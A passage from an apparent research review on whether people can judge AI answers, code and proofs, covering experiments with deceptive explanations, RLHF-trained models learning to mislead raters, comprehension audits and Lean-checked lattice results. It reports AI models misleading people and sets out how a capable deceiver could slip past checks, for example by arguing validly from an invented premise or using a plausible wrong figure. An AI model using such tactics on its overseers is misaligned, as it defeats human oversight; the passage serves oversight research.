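Judged only by overall accuracy, the explanation seems more efficient than the passages, because people reached their verdicts in one minute instead of two and a half. But they would have been more accurate if they had accepted everything ChatGPT said, since it was right on 78% of the claims. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read the explanation agreed with it 65% of the time, while people who saw only the claim reached the same wrong verdict 51% of the time. Many said that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic, or that its quotations from Wikipedia were convincing.

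When people caught a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. A reader who knows that the Bronx is in New York can notice the contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes.

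### Explanations written to deceive

A wrong verdict might mislead people even without an explanation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,192 people designed to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. About half of them rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and the rest rated trivia. They then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong, and the researchers told participants this only at the end.

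For headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false ones by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A wrong explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. So the explanation did harm of its own, though less than the verdict did. (The headline results matter more here than the trivia. One trivia item that the researchers print as an example has its labels the wrong way round: it treats as honest an explanation that the "black box" in an aircraft is black, when flight recorders are bright orange.)

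Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that honest explanations often confirm what people already think, which leaves little to change.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better protected against deceptive explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

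Bad logic did make deceptive explanations less convincing. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. When a deceptive explanation for a false headline was invalid, belief was 0.35 points lower than when it was valid, a difference about as large as the whole extra effect of explaining. But a valid argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise, and people can't find it by checking the logic. They need to know the fact or look it up. A competent deceiver would therefore argue validly from an invented premise, and learning to spot fallacies wouldn't help readers catch it.

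### Exam problems that people can't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that participants were unlikely to solve or look up. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, and gave each person eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants said whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

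One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the full *reasoning trace*, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. These argued for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
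|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the AI's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for both sides. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

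The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% among people who had no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so even the 15-point gap between the best and worst differences in the table could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that every group did badly, accepting roughly half of the wrong answers.

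People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. People also gave one-sided arguments the best ratings for showing how the AI had reached its answer. The arguments could not show this, because a different model had written them after the answer was produced.

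### Longer explanations and more confidence

An explanation can also affect how sure people are without changing what they decide. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from three language models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In one set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when those answers were no more accurate.

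Newer results are less uniform. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), raters' average confidence in their wrong judgements was 3.46 in the condition with the least information and 3.90 in the one with the most. But confidence also tracked accuracy better in the condition with the most information. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that the type of explanation substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

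Models can easily make their explanations longer. If people give longer explanations higher ratings, training on those ratings will tend to produce more length, whether or not it helps people judge the output.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, using rewards meant to stand in for human approval. People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be right. People accepted wrong answers 18 to 24 percentage points more often than before the training. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence, whereas before this training a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other.

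Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious flaws. The training program had cut the stories so short that about seven in eight examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward system did not receive the story. With so little information to learn correct answers from, the model learned to sound right instead.

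Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, using the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They didn't rerun the experiments on people or retrain the programming model, and they still think training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead. They object that the 2024 experiment shows little about how often ordinary training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper, gives some further evidence that the incentive matters. Training on feedback raised satisfaction with a model's answers, but it also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements more common.

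The reward system in the 2024 experiment had never seen the story. This flaw makes it similar to a judge who can't check a claim, because both can reward only what sounds right. The comparison isn't exact, since a model that knew more than its judge would be able to give the right answer. But whether it learned to do so would depend on whether right answers also sounded better.

### Explanations that let people verify

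Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says that a route exists from the entrance to the exit and draws it. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall. They contrast this with an AI that calls a review positive and highlights the words that most influenced its answer. The highlights may look sensible, but they don't show whether the review is positive.

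Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. In five of the studies, people who saw an AI's explanation did better than either people or the AI alone, and Fok and Weld argue that in all five the explanation made the answer easier to verify. One of the five is the founding experiment by Bowman and colleagues, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that its gain on exam questions may have come partly from people deferring to the AI. In three other results, people who saw explanations also did better than either alone, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

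Verification of this kind can meet the third requirement without any learning, which makes it attractive for oversight, but it is often impossible. Even in the maze, a line through a wall shows only that this route fails, and another may still exist. If an AI says that no route exists, it can't draw a similarly simple line that would let people check the claim.

The blood-pressure drug shows how far the account goes. Suppose the judge asks whether the trial would probably have revealed the danger if the drug injured one in fifty people with the slow enzyme. The model says yes. This is wrong, since there was an 80% chance that none of the 11 such patients would be injured. Here is an explanation that the judge can check line by line:

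1. The trial included 11 patients with the slow enzyme.
2. If the drug injures one in fifty of them, each has a 98% chance of escaping injury.
3. The chance that all 11 escape is 0.98 to the 11th power, which is 20%.
4. The trial therefore had an 80% chance of revealing the danger.

The judge can find the first number in the trial report and do the third step on a calculator, which gives 80%, not 20%. The judge can therefore reject the answer without knowing any pharmacology.

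Now suppose the model gives the same wrong answer with a different explanation. It says that the trial was large, with 3,000 patients, and that doctors tested everyone's liver once a month. It adds that this kind of damage shows up early in blood tests, so the doctors would very likely have found a real danger. The judge could confirm each of these facts and become more confident each time. Checking for false statements wouldn't expose the problem, which is that the explanation leaves out the number that matters. Some of the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study became more confident in wrong answers in this way.

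The comparison favours Fok and Weld's account, but a more careful deceiver could avoid the first explanation's weakness by keeping the calculation and using 3,000 patients instead of 11. The new explanation would be that the chance of all 3,000 escaping injury is 0.98 to the 3,000th power, or practically zero, so the trial was almost certain to reveal the danger. A reader could check the arithmetic with a calculator and find the figure of 3,000 in the trial report. The explanation would still be wrong, because only 11 of those patients were at risk.

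To catch a wrong number in the calculation, the judge has to know which number belongs there, and that requires the concept the judge lacked. Checking every line of an explanation is enough to check the answer only if the lines show whether the answer is right, as a drawn route does. For most claims about safety they don't, so the judge still needs to have learned something.

### Contradictions and sources

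In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, with prepared answers from an AI. The explanations were real AI output, and some contained mistakes that readers could check. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The AI wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

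Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted those contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The result agrees with what Si and colleagues found, and with Recchia and colleagues' first study, in which questioning exposed some of GPT-3.5's errors. But this protection is unreliable, because a competent deceiver wouldn't contradict itself.

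Kim and colleagues also tested links to sources. When people saw only an answer, they accepted 67% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones. (The wrong answers were more believable because of how the researchers had chosen the questions.) With three links added, they accepted 73% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. With an explanation but no links, they accepted 78% of the right answers and 83% of the wrong ones.

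People opened a link only about a quarter of the time, so part of the effect may come from how links look. But they also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers when links were available, and 45 of them wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer when the sources contradicted it. The sources could do this because they were real and mostly accurate. A model trying to mislead could choose sources that fit its answer.

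### Which countermeasures improve discrimination

People may reject more wrong answers with a countermeasure only because they reject more answers overall. The table shows how often, on average, people accepted right and wrong answers without and with each of several countermeasures. The last column gives d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, calculated from those averages.

| Countermeasure | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
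|---|---|---|---|
| Links added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | −0.33 → 0.15 |
| Links added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 80% | 83% → 77% | −0.17 → 0.10 |
| Wikipedia passages added to an explanation (Si and colleagues) | 87% → 87% | 65% → 57% | 0.74 → 0.95 |
| Arguments for both sides instead of one (Si and colleagues) | 87% → 73% | 65% → 44% | 0.74 → 0.76 |
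| Arguments for both sides instead of one (Palod and colleagues) | 74% → 68% | 58% → 47% | 0.44 → 0.54 |

Showing sources is the only method here that lowered acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones. The effect of adding links to bare answers is statistically significant, but the effect of adding passages to an explanation could be due to chance. People who saw the passages without ChatGPT's explanation rejected its wrong verdicts more often than people who saw both (54% against 43%), though that difference could also be due to chance.

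Arguments for both sides mostly made people less willing to accept the AI's answer. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides did not see ChatGPT's verdict, so "accepting" it means reaching the same verdict. They often had to choose between two convincing arguments, one of them false. For example, one claim put the baseball manager Joe Torre third on the all-time list of wins, when he was fifth, and ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated the claim as a fact from Wikipedia. Recchia and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues, likewise found that opposing arguments reduced people's reliance on the AI without clearly making them more selective about when to rely on it.

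Greater wariness can still be worthwhile. In Si and colleagues' study, showing people both sides led to 14 fewer correct verdicts per 100 claims on which the model was right, and 21 more per 100 on which it was wrong. At those rates, showing both sides raises overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so this is worthwhile if accepting a wrong verdict is at least 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If the effects stayed the same with a model that is right 99% of the time, accepting a wrong verdict would have to be at least 66 times as bad.

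Explaining the AI's uncertainty had less effect than supporters of the idea hoped. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check with an AI's help. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to open two documents of evidence. Some also saw an ordinary explanation, and others an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. People could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

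With ordinary explanations, people used 76% of the AI's right verdicts and 39% of its wrong ones. The figures were 71% and 32% with explanations of uncertainty, and 73% and 36% with no explanation. These differences could be due to chance, but the lower figures with explanations of uncertainty suggest that people were slightly more cautious about right and wrong verdicts alike. All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and most people said they relied on the documents. The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much the documents contributed.

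Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. An explanation that saves a judge from reading the documents is useful when it is right, but the judge needs them to find out if it is wrong.

Matching an explanation's wording to the model's own confidence looks more promising. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when explanations sounded doubtful for answers the model had assigned a low probability. The wording showed people how confident the model was, but didn't teach them to find errors themselves. The method can't help when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, and a deceptive model could sound certain even when its confidence was low.

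General warnings do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took its advice on diagnoses. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular falsehoods. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail worked better, improving people's detection of errors in three kinds of task. People can use such descriptions to decide which answers to doubt, but only if somebody has already found the pattern of failures.

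A last option is to require people to make a judgement before they see the AI's answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. People who have committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. But every participant in Danry and colleagues' experiment rated each headline before seeing the verdict, and deceptive explanations still swayed them. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study also gave their own estimates first and still grew more confident in wrong answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the first judgement, so committing first may have helped somewhat, but it wasn't enough to prevent these effects. It probably helps most when people know something about the subject, and a judge who knows far less than the model may only be guessing.

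## Whether people understand AI output in research and software work

Every experiment described so far checked people's judgments against known correct answers. A company that builds its next AI model with code written by the current one has no such answers, and may learn that its staff missed an error only when something breaks. Evidence about whether the staff still understand the code has to come from their own reports and from records of code reviews.

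*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites public reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of each company's new code. It also cites a public figure that Claude models "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026. "Led" means that the model does most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result, all of which the person can do without understanding the result.

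One Anthropic employee recalled days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. A colleague of his who posts as roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

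Three remarks are too few to show what is typical, and people who still read everything have less reason to post about it. But the companies publish no figures on understanding to check the remarks against. The closest measure is how often people step in to correct an agent, and an engineer may step in because a test failed, without having read the code.

### Longer changes, fewer comments per line

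Open-source projects keep a public record of human review. Programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, which others can review and comment on before accepting them. The audit proposal analysed 2,135 software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the later period.

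The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. Its second and fourth rows follow from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted pull requests that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
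| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, mostly because pull requests got longer rather than because reviewers' attention collapsed. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, and reviewers still wrote roughly one on each.

Bulk accounts, which had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter, got much less review. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout the period, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, which suggests that much of the decline came from new projects entering the sample.

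None of this measures understanding directly. A reviewer can read carefully without leaving a comment, and automated tests or AI reviewers may now catch problems that people used to point out. These projects are public, and the companies may review their private code more or less closely. The researchers would use such figures only to help auditors decide where to look.

### Too much to read or too hard to understand

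An engineer may fail to understand a model's code because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult. More time would solve only the first problem, so having people study a random sample closely helps only when the problem is volume.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* treats the volume of AI output as the more immediate danger. Shlegeris similarly called scalable oversight mainly a quantitative problem. Both remarks from OpenAI fit this view because they describe code that people don't read, rather than code they can't follow.

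However, people also miss errors when there is little to read. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers use a coding agent to complete six Python tasks, each requiring only a single function. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

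Difficulty explains part of this. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Attention seems to matter as well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task on which the checks had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but an obvious failure seems to make people alert only briefly. With a model that is nearly always right, people would see few such failures.

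### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Reviewing a large volume of AI output may also make people worse at judging it over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent repeatedly asks for approval, people stop reading what they approve. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and lose track of what the agent is doing. They are then less able to make decisions that need an expert than they were at the start.

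They add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even less likely.

This position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Some links in its argument have direct support, such as Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers with an AI assistant learned less about the code they produced, but the training loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it goes, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

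Mitchell and colleagues list several remedies. Planting known errors in an agent's output is especially useful, because the company then knows which changes reviewers should reject. If reviewers accept 95% of ordinary changes and 90% of those with planted errors, they can barely tell the two apart. The method tests only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to monitor staff. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that companies rotate them between tasks. Boredom is an obstacle. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference.

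### Explaining the work to an auditor

A *comprehension audit* tests understanding more directly, by asking people to explain what they have approved. Independent auditors choose and study a contribution, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. At short notice, they then question the people responsible in a meeting of up to about ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Each important aspect of the work needs at least one person who understands it.

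How much they have to understand depends on the aspect:

| Depth required | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, what the code does, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last tier exists because nobody can yet fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. Staff don't need to know more about this than researchers in the field do.

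A team can pass, pass on condition that it closes a gap, or fail. After a failure, work on the contribution stops, and so does any release that depends on it, until the auditors confirm that the team understands the contribution. After repeated failures, a department can lose its right to release anything.

The proposal uses an invented case to show what such an audit might find. A team has built a system that tries many ways of training a model, scores each run and passes the best one on to other teams. AI wrote about 70% of the code. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore have ranked first, and nobody in the room knows whether one has.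 The team fails the audit, although a person had reviewed every change.

The leader's belief about the code was plausible but wrong. A follow-up question revealed the error, which an approval would never have done. However, the audit doesn't establish that the work is right. In a second invented case, an engineer discards an odd result for reasons that don't hold up. The team still passes because the engineer can discuss the decision and admits under questioning that it can't be justified. A team could also describe its code accurately but fail to recognise a flaw that the model had put there.

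The proposal builds on an idea that Lin and colleagues published earlier in 2026. They suggested that oversight becomes an empty formality when human understanding falls below a minimum level, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They recommended regular checks, without AI help, on whether people are still above it. Comprehension audits add independent examiners and consequences to these checks. But the rubric's pass mark is a judgement, since nobody has yet shown how much understanding people need to catch the errors that matter.

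Random sampling reduces the number of audits needed. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The researchers propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months. Each would take about 45 hours of the auditors' time and seven hours of staff time, for a total of about 1,000 and 150 hours. They consider this modest for a leading AI company, but the auditors need as much technical knowledge as the people they question, and few organisations have such auditors.

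Nobody has tried the method yet. The pilot would test whether two auditors grade the same meeting alike, with a target of 90% agreement. If every team passed, the pilot could not show whether audits work, because the staff might understand their code or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions. Auditors whose income or access depends on the company may also hesitate to fail anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but neither has committed to testing what its staff understand.

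Audits mainly help when there is too much AI output to read, because checking a sample can reveal that people have stopped reading it. They help much less when the output is too difficult to understand, because the lowest tier doesn't require staff to explain output that nobody can explain.

### Cryptographers and a result found by Claude

Mathematics offers a case in which outside experts had to judge AI work at the edge of their field. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an unreleased Claude model had found about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use lattices to build encryption that should resist quantum computers. They often choose lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption more efficient, and two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such lattices. The model found a quantum algorithm that solves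 some problems on structured lattices much faster than anyone had thought possible, provided that the structure is large enough. (These results are separate from the weaknesses in older cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5.)

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a new panel of 21 experts. The conclusions in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) rest on three kinds of support.

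The panel made its own estimate of how many quantum operations the attack would need to break the standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be far too few for the smallest versions, so the attack is much worse than older methods that are already impractical. But the members used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate the number of operations, so even this judgement relied partly on AI.

For other points, the panel relied on Anthropic's word that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. A failed search is reassuring only if it was thorough, and a published theorem can't show how thorough the search was. So the panel asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

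As a third kind of support, Anthropic released versions of the papers in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The panel does not mention Lean or say whether its members worked through the proofs. Because the proofs were machine-checked, the members had less need to do so and could spend their two weeks on what the theorem meant for the standards.

The theorem alone does not settle that question. It gives the attack's running time as roughly n to the power c × log n, where n measures the size of the structure and c is a constant. Both standards keep n at 256. With logarithms to base 2, the theorem allows a c of 1, which would give 2⁶⁴ operations, a large but conceivable number, or a c of 20, which would give 2¹²⁸⁰. To judge the danger, people had to work out how the algorithm would run at the sizes in use and how far others might improve it. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's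 lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) expected that working out what the results mean for the standards would take weeks or months, not days.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker such as Lean lets people rely on an argument they haven't read. It examines every step, unlike the random checks in an interactive proof, and it works even if the proof is a thousand pages long or nobody can follow it. But Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn other mathematicians in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the certificate doesn't show that the statement means what they think it means.

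Suppose a model reports that an algorithm breaks every lattice of a certain kind. To state this in Lean, the model first has to define that kind of lattice. By mistake, it writes a definition that requires some quantity to be both greater than 5 and less than 5. No lattice meets that condition, so the claim that the algorithm breaks every such lattice is true even if the algorithm does nothing, and Lean will accept the proof. Because the proof is valid, a person can catch the mistake only by reading the definition and knowing what it should have been.

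People who publish such proofs acknowledge the problem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that the proofs pass the checker but that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) likewise says of the lattice papers that formal correctness doesn't show that the Lean code matches every published claim.

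The amount of AI output to check is a problem here too, though a milder one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, readers should run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and nobody had yet done so systematically for these papers. Running those tests is still far less work than reading the proofs. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

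A judge who uses a checker such as Lean can skip the proof but still has to understand the definitions and the final statement. For the lattice papers, that means knowing what a structured lattice is and which ones matter in practice. Trained cryptographers already know this. Someone who doesn't could ask the model to explain its definitions, but would then depend on the model for the one part that Lean can't check.

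Most software has no such statement. An engineer could in principle ask for a proof that the training system in the audit example ranks its runs correctly, but would first have to define "correctly" for a run that stops early. The team in that example had not noticed that this needed defining.
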